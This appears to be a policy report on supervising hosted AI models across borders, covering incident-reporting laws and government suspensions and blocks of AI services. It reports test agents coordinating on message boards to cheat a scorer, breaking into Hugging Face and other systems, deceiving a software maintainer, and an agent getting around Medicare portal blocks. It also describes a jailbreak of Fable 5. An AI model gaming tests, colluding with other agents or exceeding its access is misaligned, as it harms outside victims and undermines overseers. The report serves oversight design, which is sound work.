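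A supervisor can avoid some of these obstacles by asking a foreign authority to answer a question from the logs instead of requesting the logs themselves. Sweden's authority could ask an American one how often a particular version of the model had wrongly rejected a certain kind of claim. This works only if the American authority has the power to inspect the logs in Virginia and the Swedish authority trusts its count. The Swedish authority could also send an inspector to read the logs there, much as METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises.

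### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but according to METR, about 1,200 of them used a shared message board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Most of the messages were about ways to cheat on the test.

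About 700 of these agents took part in the attack between 11 and 13 July. METR's investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to get the answers. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

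OpenAI had had warnings for two months:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a supervisor could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal system | Messages between agents that should have worked alone |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed such access and message-board activity | The team's observations |
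| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it | The alert and the decision to continue |
| 4–5 July | The shared system failed, and staff found that somebody had gained administrator-level control | The outage and the evidence of a break-in |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed after repairs | The decision to restart |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response, and that in early July its incident response leaders did not understand the importance of the message board. OpenAI's own employees had access, so access alone would not have been enough for an embedded evaluator, who would also have needed the right to take the matter to someone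 who could stop the tests.

OpenAI is the only source for most of this early history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal scope as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts its team read were from 7 July or later. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. METR has said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation would also examine whether training had encouraged the behaviour.

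OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning much more widely. It claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it is easier to detect an attack after studying it. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. A supervisor could check whether they do by asking for every such alert and the time the activity stopped.

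### AISI's 122 runs

Like OpenAI, AISI has had test agents act without permission. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

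Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went wrong, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These figures shouldn't be taken as rates for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately turned off the developers' cyber filters, allowed internet access, and misconfigured some of the tasks so that they appeared unsolvable. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

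The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now introducing monitoring that follows tests as they run, which might have caught the problem up to three days earlier.

### What a test of one copy cannot show

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to contact other agents in a given run. A tester who runs it 100 times, each time alone, has about a 10% chance of seeing it try. If 1,200 agents run at once, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will try. One may be enough to draw in others if they can read what it writes. One agent set up the main message board at OpenAI, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours.

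Testing one copy alone also misses the effect of messages from other agents and cannot measure what a group can do. OpenAI found that such messages had caused its models to deviate from their goals. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. One agent became a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

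A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible pairs, so testers can't examine every combination. They can run a few hundred copies together, give them some impossible tasks, and plant misleading messages to see how far the messages spread. Testers should also include different models, because a real service will have several versions running at once.

OpenAI attributes the July attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The combination may be rare in testing, but a large commercial service could easily have all three. Customers ask for impossible things, developers sell persistence as a feature, and agents that browse the web read what other agents have posted there. However, commercial versions have filters and instructions that the test versions lacked, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

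A supervisor should find out where an agent can write something that other agents can read, and whether the developer can stop every agent that uses such a place. Some of these places will be outside the developer's control. AISI's agent, for example, left its offers of collaboration on GitHub, a public code-sharing site where any company's agents could have found them. A supervisor who can see only one company's logs would see only that company's side of any exchange.

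## Reporting incidents across borders

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI had a record of the break-in by 12 August but told the Australian government only on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this was "way too long", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

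The harm was small, because the portal holds aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But a government learned about a break-in on its own server nearly three months late, and probably no AI law required OpenAI to tell it.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges a country's reporting system by whether it has an official channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for passing reports on, and published records of real cases. Most systems lack several of these.

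### What counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California, New York and Illinois use the term *critical safety incident*. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

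- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

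A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An earlier version of New York's law set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

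Only the fourth kind covers a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that waiting for harm makes little sense for some events. If a thief copies a model's weights in March and uses them in an attack in October, the developer could report the theft in March but may never learn about the attack, because the thief runs the copy on machines outside the developer's control.

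Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list of reportable incidents for AI, which includes stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of the developer's control. The list should also include an AI agent breaking into an outside organisation's systems, since the victim may have a security hole to repair.

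The researchers tried their own criteria on ten cases. Five qualified for international escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. Although the framework was built to catch near misses, the three excluded cases include an alleged ricin plot that the researchers themselves label a near miss. The exercise can't show how often such rules fail, because it covers ten cases chosen by the people who wrote the criteria.

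### Who reports, and how quickly

The table compares the main rules. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Anthropic's draft bill is one of several competing federal proposals. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that bipartisan bills in Congress also include incident reporting.

| Rule | What developers report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
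| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
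| California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a finding or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Illinois | Critical safety incidents | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
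| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Major safety incidents | The Commerce Department | 72 hours, for outside evaluators who find certain imminent risks |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the interpretation in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in the three states can use, which includes practically every major one in the world.

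In New York and Illinois, every developer of a frontier model must report incidents, whatever its revenue. But the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a smaller one could leave an incident unreported without risking a fine.

The developer is often the last to see harm caused by its model. If the Swedish insurer's assistant rejected valid claims, the insurer or its customers would notice first. The EU requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The American states allow members of the public to report incidents but don't require them to, and New York's office must review reports from developers but can ignore those from anyone else.

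When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. A developer that must report within 72 hours of *concluding* that an incident happened can investigate for a month first. New York and Illinois prevent this by counting from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened. OpenAI attributed the gap between finding the Medicare break-in and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Under the New York rule, it would have had to report first and could have corrected the details later.

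### From first report to publication

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a first report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. The state's reporting form also covers whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer can't be expected to know much more than this after 72 hours.

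The EU code calls for more detail, including the chain of events, the model involved, the harm and the victims, what the developer has done in response, and any related near misses. A developer that signs the code updates the authorities at least every four weeks while the incident continues and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

For a model used worldwide, a first report should also name the version, the countries it served, and any outside organisation affected, so that the recipient can quickly judge how urgent the incident is. If agents are still running, someone has to decide whether to stop them. If a victim has an unrepaired security hole, the victim needs the technical details that day, even if nobody else does. A fault that has ended and hurt nobody can wait until the next day.

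The American laws let officials decide whether to pass a report on. New York's office may send one to "other governmental entities" after considering how serious the incident is and whether the danger continues. Illinois may inform its own legislature, governor and agencies, and the federal government, but its law lists no foreign recipient.

The public will learn very little from these reports. New York and Illinois exempt them from freedom-of-information requests and will publish yearly summaries with anonymised totals, starting in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. So few companies train frontier models that a summary may have to be too vague to teach other developers anything if it is to hide which company reported an incident.

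### When Australia should have heard

The Medicare delay, from the break-in to the email, was just under 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, and the email at 2:42 am on 10 September. Public accounts usually give the delay as 84 days because they count from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

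The next table gives Australian dates and assumes that every rule was in force. It uses 12 August as the date of discovery because the documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by then, but OpenAI may have known a little earlier.

| Rule | Due if the clock starts at discovery | Due if the clock starts at the event | Does the rule cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 27 August | 4 July | Almost certainly not, as this was an internal research agent and caused none of the listed harms |
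| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No fixed date | No fixed date | Probably not |
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity | 17 August | 24 June | Perhaps, if the breach counts as serious |
| California | 27 August | 4 July | Probably not |
| New York | 15 August | 22 June | Probably not |
| Illinois | 15 August | 22 June | Probably not |

Anthropic's draft has no row because Baker Botts' summary gives a deadline only for evaluators.

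OpenAI's email came 14 days after California's reporting deadline would have passed and 26 days after New York's. But the incident probably didn't trigger either deadline. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas this agent got around Australia's controls.

Even a report filed on time might not have reached the victim. The rules direct reports to offices in Brussels, California, New York and Illinois, but none of the rules requires the developer to tell the owner of the computer that its agent broke into. A foreign victim would have depended on an official to pass the report on. A regulator could also require the developer to notify the affected organisation and its country's cybersecurity agency directly, by the same deadline as the official report.

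If the deadline had run from the event itself, the report would have been due in June or early July, before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Of the roughly 83 days, about 54 passed before the 12 August record and 29 after it. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period, because the first depends on how closely the company monitors its agents.

If the reporting deadline ran from the time of the incident, developers would be under pressure to monitor more closely. But a company that found an old incident would already have missed the deadline, which would discourage it from searching old logs. It would be better to set the deadline from the time of discovery and separately require developers to review the activity of agents with internet access within a fixed time, perhaps a week. Regulators could then fine a company for skipping the review, even if nothing had gone wrong.

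Part of the delay happened in Australia. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

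Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better and said the inbox attracted hoaxes. A message with a standard heading, sent to a contact point staffed around the clock, would have been much harder to mistake for a hoax.

### One event in many countries

The Medicare break-in had one victim in one country, but a fault in a hosted model can cause harm in a hundred countries at once. When that happens, the rules lead to too many reports in some places and none in others.

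A developer with a critical safety incident would have to inform one office in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and perhaps the AI Office, all on different deadlines. A company like OpenAI can manage that paperwork. Duplicate records are a bigger problem, because the five offices may each open a file on the same event, and anyone who adds up their yearly totals will then count it five times. A shared case number would solve this. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, already groups several reports about the Medicare break-in under one entry.

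Small harms spread across many countries are harder to recognize as one incident. Suppose agents on a service with 1.2 billion users start taking money from their users by false pretences, and one user in 1,000 loses $1,000. The total is $1.2 billion, above the American threshold. But a country with 0.1% of the users would have 1,200 victims and $1.2 million in losses, which its police could easily treat as ordinary online fraud. Even the developer might not have to report the losses, because the American definition refers to "a single incident" and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, California's law has no rule for combining related cases.

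European financial law requires banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause and compare the total with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or two affected EU countries. AI developers are well placed to do the same because they can see which model version produced each failure.

Some harms are spread across many users rather than occurring as single events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people at the time, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this counted as an incident, there would be one to report every week, and officials would soon stop reading the reports. They suggest copying banks' fraud monitoring, which sets off an alert when losses rise above an agreed level. With 1.2 billion users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would mean another 120,000 people.

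This seems right for sudden changes, such as after an update, but it works badly for a problem that was already serious when measurement began, or one that grows slowly enough for everyone to get used to it. Developers also measure different things. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has studied how often conversations could leave users less able to judge and act for themselves. Regulators would have to agree on categories before they could compare the figures.

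A public report of the Medicare break-in on 12 August would have told criminals about a security hole that nobody had repaired. OpenAI's published framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware. The company published six other cases on 16 September but did not include the Medicare case. Delaying publication is sensible, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim, who has to make the repair. The Australian documents show that officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Agreeing on a publication date would have helped both sides.

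Many countries have no one to receive a report. Schwab and colleagues consider a reporting duty complete if it names a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a penalty. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions they examined have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Outside the EU, none has a binding duty in force that applies to model providers. South Korea regulates these providers, but its only reporting duty applies to financial firms. Australia has non-binding guidance.

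### A common form, one entry point and a hotline

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Governments can build the framework into their own rules but don't have to. If they did, an office in Nairobi could read a report written for one in Brussels, and duplicate reports would be easier to spot. The framework doesn't set a deadline for reporting or establish a body to receive reports, so on its own it would have changed little in the Medicare case beyond making OpenAI's email easier to recognise.

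A *single entry point* would do more, because the developer would file one report and the receiving body would notify every country concerned. Parts of this exist within the EU and the United States. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act let some providers report to the AI Office instead of going through member states. New York and Illinois can accept a report made under an equivalent federal law, if Congress passes one. New York would still get a copy at the same time as the federal authorities.

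No such arrangement covers the whole world, and the choice of who runs one would be sensitive. If American developers reported only to their own government, it could decide when, or whether, other countries learned about a fault. The New York rule on copies is a good model. The system could automatically send the basic facts to all affected countries and give the technical details only to those that need them to make repairs. Countries without an AI regulator could name their cybersecurity agency as the contact, which costs little and doesn't require a new AI law.

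The United States and China, which build most of the leading models, have started with something narrower. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel between them for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They might need it for incidents like the Medicare case, in which an agent on American servers broke into a foreign government's computer. From the outside, this would look much like an American intelligence operation. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, a quick call might have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding.

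But the US government can only pass on what it knows, and an agreement between governments doesn't by itself make a company report anything. The channel would not have helped during the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the break-in and hadn't told the victim. Australia, Brazil and Kenya aren't part of the agreement, so it doesn't help them.

### Whether strict duties discourage detection

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The discovery led to a public rebuke from a prime minister and an Australian taskforce that will consider whether anyone committed a crime. Another company might conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents. This is the main objection to strict reporting duties, and the case gives it some support.

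Aviation has dealt with the same problem for decades. International rules provide for investigations of near misses to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally won't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, although accidents and crimes are excluded. European law combines a strict duty to report with protection for those who do. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers must report certain events within 72 hours, and the law protects them from punishment for honest mistakes but not for deliberate or reckless conduct.

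The comparison is imperfect because aviation reporting systems mostly protect individuals. A pilot who admits to misreading an instrument risks her career, while a company like OpenAI can easily afford a $1 million fine. If regulators gave companies the same immunity, a developer could avoid penalties by reporting every break-in its agents committed, without having to prevent any.

AI engineers are closer to the pilots. Illinois already forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, but engineers who admit to ignoring an alert need protection too. For the company, the regulator could agree not to use a report as grounds for a fine, but only for near misses that the company finds itself and reports on time. This protection would not cover harm to outsiders, repeated failures to fix the same fault, or a decision to keep quiet. Under such a rule, OpenAI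 could have reported the Medicare break-in in August without being fined for finding it, but would have had no protection for the weeks it waited to tell Australia.

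## Suspending or restricting the service

A government that learns of a dangerous fault in a running model can ask the developer to repair it, restrict the service or stop it. The US order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the fullest test so far of stopping a hosted model. The government and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how dangerous the fault was.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. The model it announced in April was Claude Mythos Preview, although some legal commentary, including Mondaq's, dates Mythos 5 to that month.

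Researchers at Amazon soon found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly phoned the administration on Thursday about the finding.

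At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everybody.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
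|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | A small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Second letter, easing the order | Nobody | Listed organisations and their foreign employees, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Nobody until the next day | The same organisations |
| 1 July | Return | Users worldwide, first on Anthropic's own products | US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

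Ordinary users therefore waited 19 days for Fable 5. The 26 June list contained more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters count cited in The State of AI.

Anthropic says the first letter gave no details of the security concern, so what is known of the government's reasons comes mostly from what officials and their allies said afterwards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to a summary of his account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

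On the day of the order, Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that if governments recalled models for such findings, almost no developer could release a new one. It later tested eight other models on the exploit from Amazon's report, and all eight, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

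This is good evidence that the material in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have produced. Since Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, an official who hears of a flaw in the filter has some reason to act before anyone knows how serious it is, but this supports only a suspension of a few days while testers find out.

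*Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) lists two other explanations for the suspension: Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, and its quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the matter. The jailbreak explanation best fits how the suspension ended, because Anthropic's main change to the product was a filter. However, the letter of 26 June also referred to "diversion risks", an export-control term for technology reaching the wrong people, which would fit the report of China-linked access.

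The new filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department had treated the old safeguards as inadequate even though its own testers considered them strong.

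Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd word here because the president had signed an order on 2 June that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the administration for bypassing that order ten days later and using the "least answerable instrument it had".

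On 18 June, while the models were still off, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had tested Fable 5, whether other models on sale had the same capability, whether Commerce had first asked Anthropic to fix the fault voluntarily, and what the company had to do to get the order lifted.

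Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered some of this at a House hearing in July. He said the government had acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that "it wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said none needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

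### Does answering a question export anything?

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Normally a company can look up whether its product needs a licence. An *"is informed" letter* is a private notice from BIS that one company now needs a licence for a particular item or customer. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had earlier sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China.

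Commerce still needed a legal basis for the requirement, and its letter cited two. The first was a rule on uses by the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with how Commerce used this rule, because the order applied to people from every country, including Sweden and Canada, and Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence use it had in mind. The second was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say the same statute requires. Kessler's testimony suggests Commerce skipped at least the interagency part.

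The next step is to identify an export, which ordinarily means sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States. A *deemed export* happens inside the country, when somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, and the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opens the file of Fable 5's weights, the company has arguably exported the weights to Canada. An engineer with permanent residence in the United States doesn't count as foreign. Chris McGuire, a former official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of its effect on American business.

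Ordinary users send a question and get text back, while the weights stay on the server. The best argument against Commerce is that this doesn't release any technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. And the deemed-export rule leaves out *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of this laborious work doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model one. The House also seems to have seen a gap in the law. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote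 use of controlled American technology.

Commerce's best reply begins with distillation, which can take much of a model's capability abroad even if the weights stay where they are. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. Commerce could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

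However, the letter named two whole models and didn't specify any kind of answer. To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. Rozenshtein points out that this is the factual question the two sides disputed. He considers the legal framework plausible at first sight, while Harvard Law Review calls the directive's legal backing novel and uncertain.

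Commerce's position looks strong for foreign employees who handle the weights. It may also be strong for copies of the weights that a cloud company keeps abroad, since putting a copy on a server in Stockholm is an export in the ordinary sense. It is weakest for the Swedish insurer's employee, who asks the model about a claim and receives a written answer.

A court might have settled some of this. Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June because its Canadian programmers had lost access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded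 its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations. Legion had few other arguments available, because the Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies.

Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government lifted the order. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export. Hoefer warns that when the law is unsettled in this way, each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, until the precedents work like a rule that nobody debated. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter suggests this had already begun.

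### Blocks by user countries

User countries have also blocked AI services, but with very different effects. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, told people too little about it, and didn't check whether users were children. In response, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The Garante published a list of conditions on 11 April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to their data being used for training, and a question about users' age.

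Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe after Italy banned ChatGPT. Output on GitHub from programmers in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of VPNs and similar tools rose. Some people evidently got around the ban, so it prevented less use than it legally covered.

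In January 2026, three countries blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it on the social network X to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines followed within days. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and found that the safeguards described in their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

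| | Italy, ChatGPT | Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok | United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Data protection | Sexualised images made without consent | National security |
| Who cut access | OpenAI, for users in Italy | The authorities, through internet providers | Anthropic, for users everywhere |
| Time without the service | About four weeks | 22 days in Indonesia, 12 in Malaysia | 19 days for Fable 5 |
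| Ways around it | VPNs, and other products built on OpenAI's models | VPNs | None, apart from using another model |

The American order was the only one that people could not get around with a VPN, because Anthropic shut off the models themselves. A user country usually blocks only a website or an app, so the model can remain available through other services. During the Italian block, Italians could still get answers from an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Bing. If Sweden blocked Anthropic's website, the insurer's assistant would keep working because its requests go through Amazon.

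User countries were more open about their reasons, though. Italians could read the Garante's objections and, after twelve days, what OpenAI had to do about them. The Swedish insurer could learn the American government's reasons only from press reports and a letter that Bloomberg published four days after the order.

### A ladder of measures

Regulators have many options between doing nothing and stopping a model. The table lists seven, roughly from mildest to most severe. The speeds are estimates for a developer that has prepared for the measure.

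| Measure | Evidence needed | Speed | People affected | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a filter | A way past the filter that testers can repeat | Hours for a crude filter, days or weeks for a precise one | Users whose harmless requests resemble the blocked ones | Refine the filter as false alarms come in |
| Disable a capability | Harm from the capability that filters don't prevent | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses that capability | Restore it after tests of the repair |
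| Stop agents' tools | Agents acting outside their tasks | Minutes | Customers with agents at work | Clean up what the agents left behind, then restart in stages |
| Return to an earlier version | A fault that appeared with an update | Hours | All users, who get an older service | Release the corrected version in stages |
| Limit user groups | A danger that depends on who the user is | Days, or longer if the developer must first check identities | The excluded groups | Widen the list, or let the limit expire |
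| Block a region | A breach of that region's law, or harm concentrated there | Hours to days | Users in the region without a VPN | Meet published conditions |
| Stop everything | A grave danger in the near future that no milder measure contains | Minutes to hours | Every user and every product built on the model | Outside tests of the repair, then a staged return |

The order isn't strict, because blocking the service in a small country affects fewer people than switching off image editing worldwide. Some measures also have side effects not shown in the table. If a developer withdraws tools from a million agents at once, some will have paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel. The developer therefore needs a way to finish or reverse such tasks, except when the agents are doing harm and must stop immediately.

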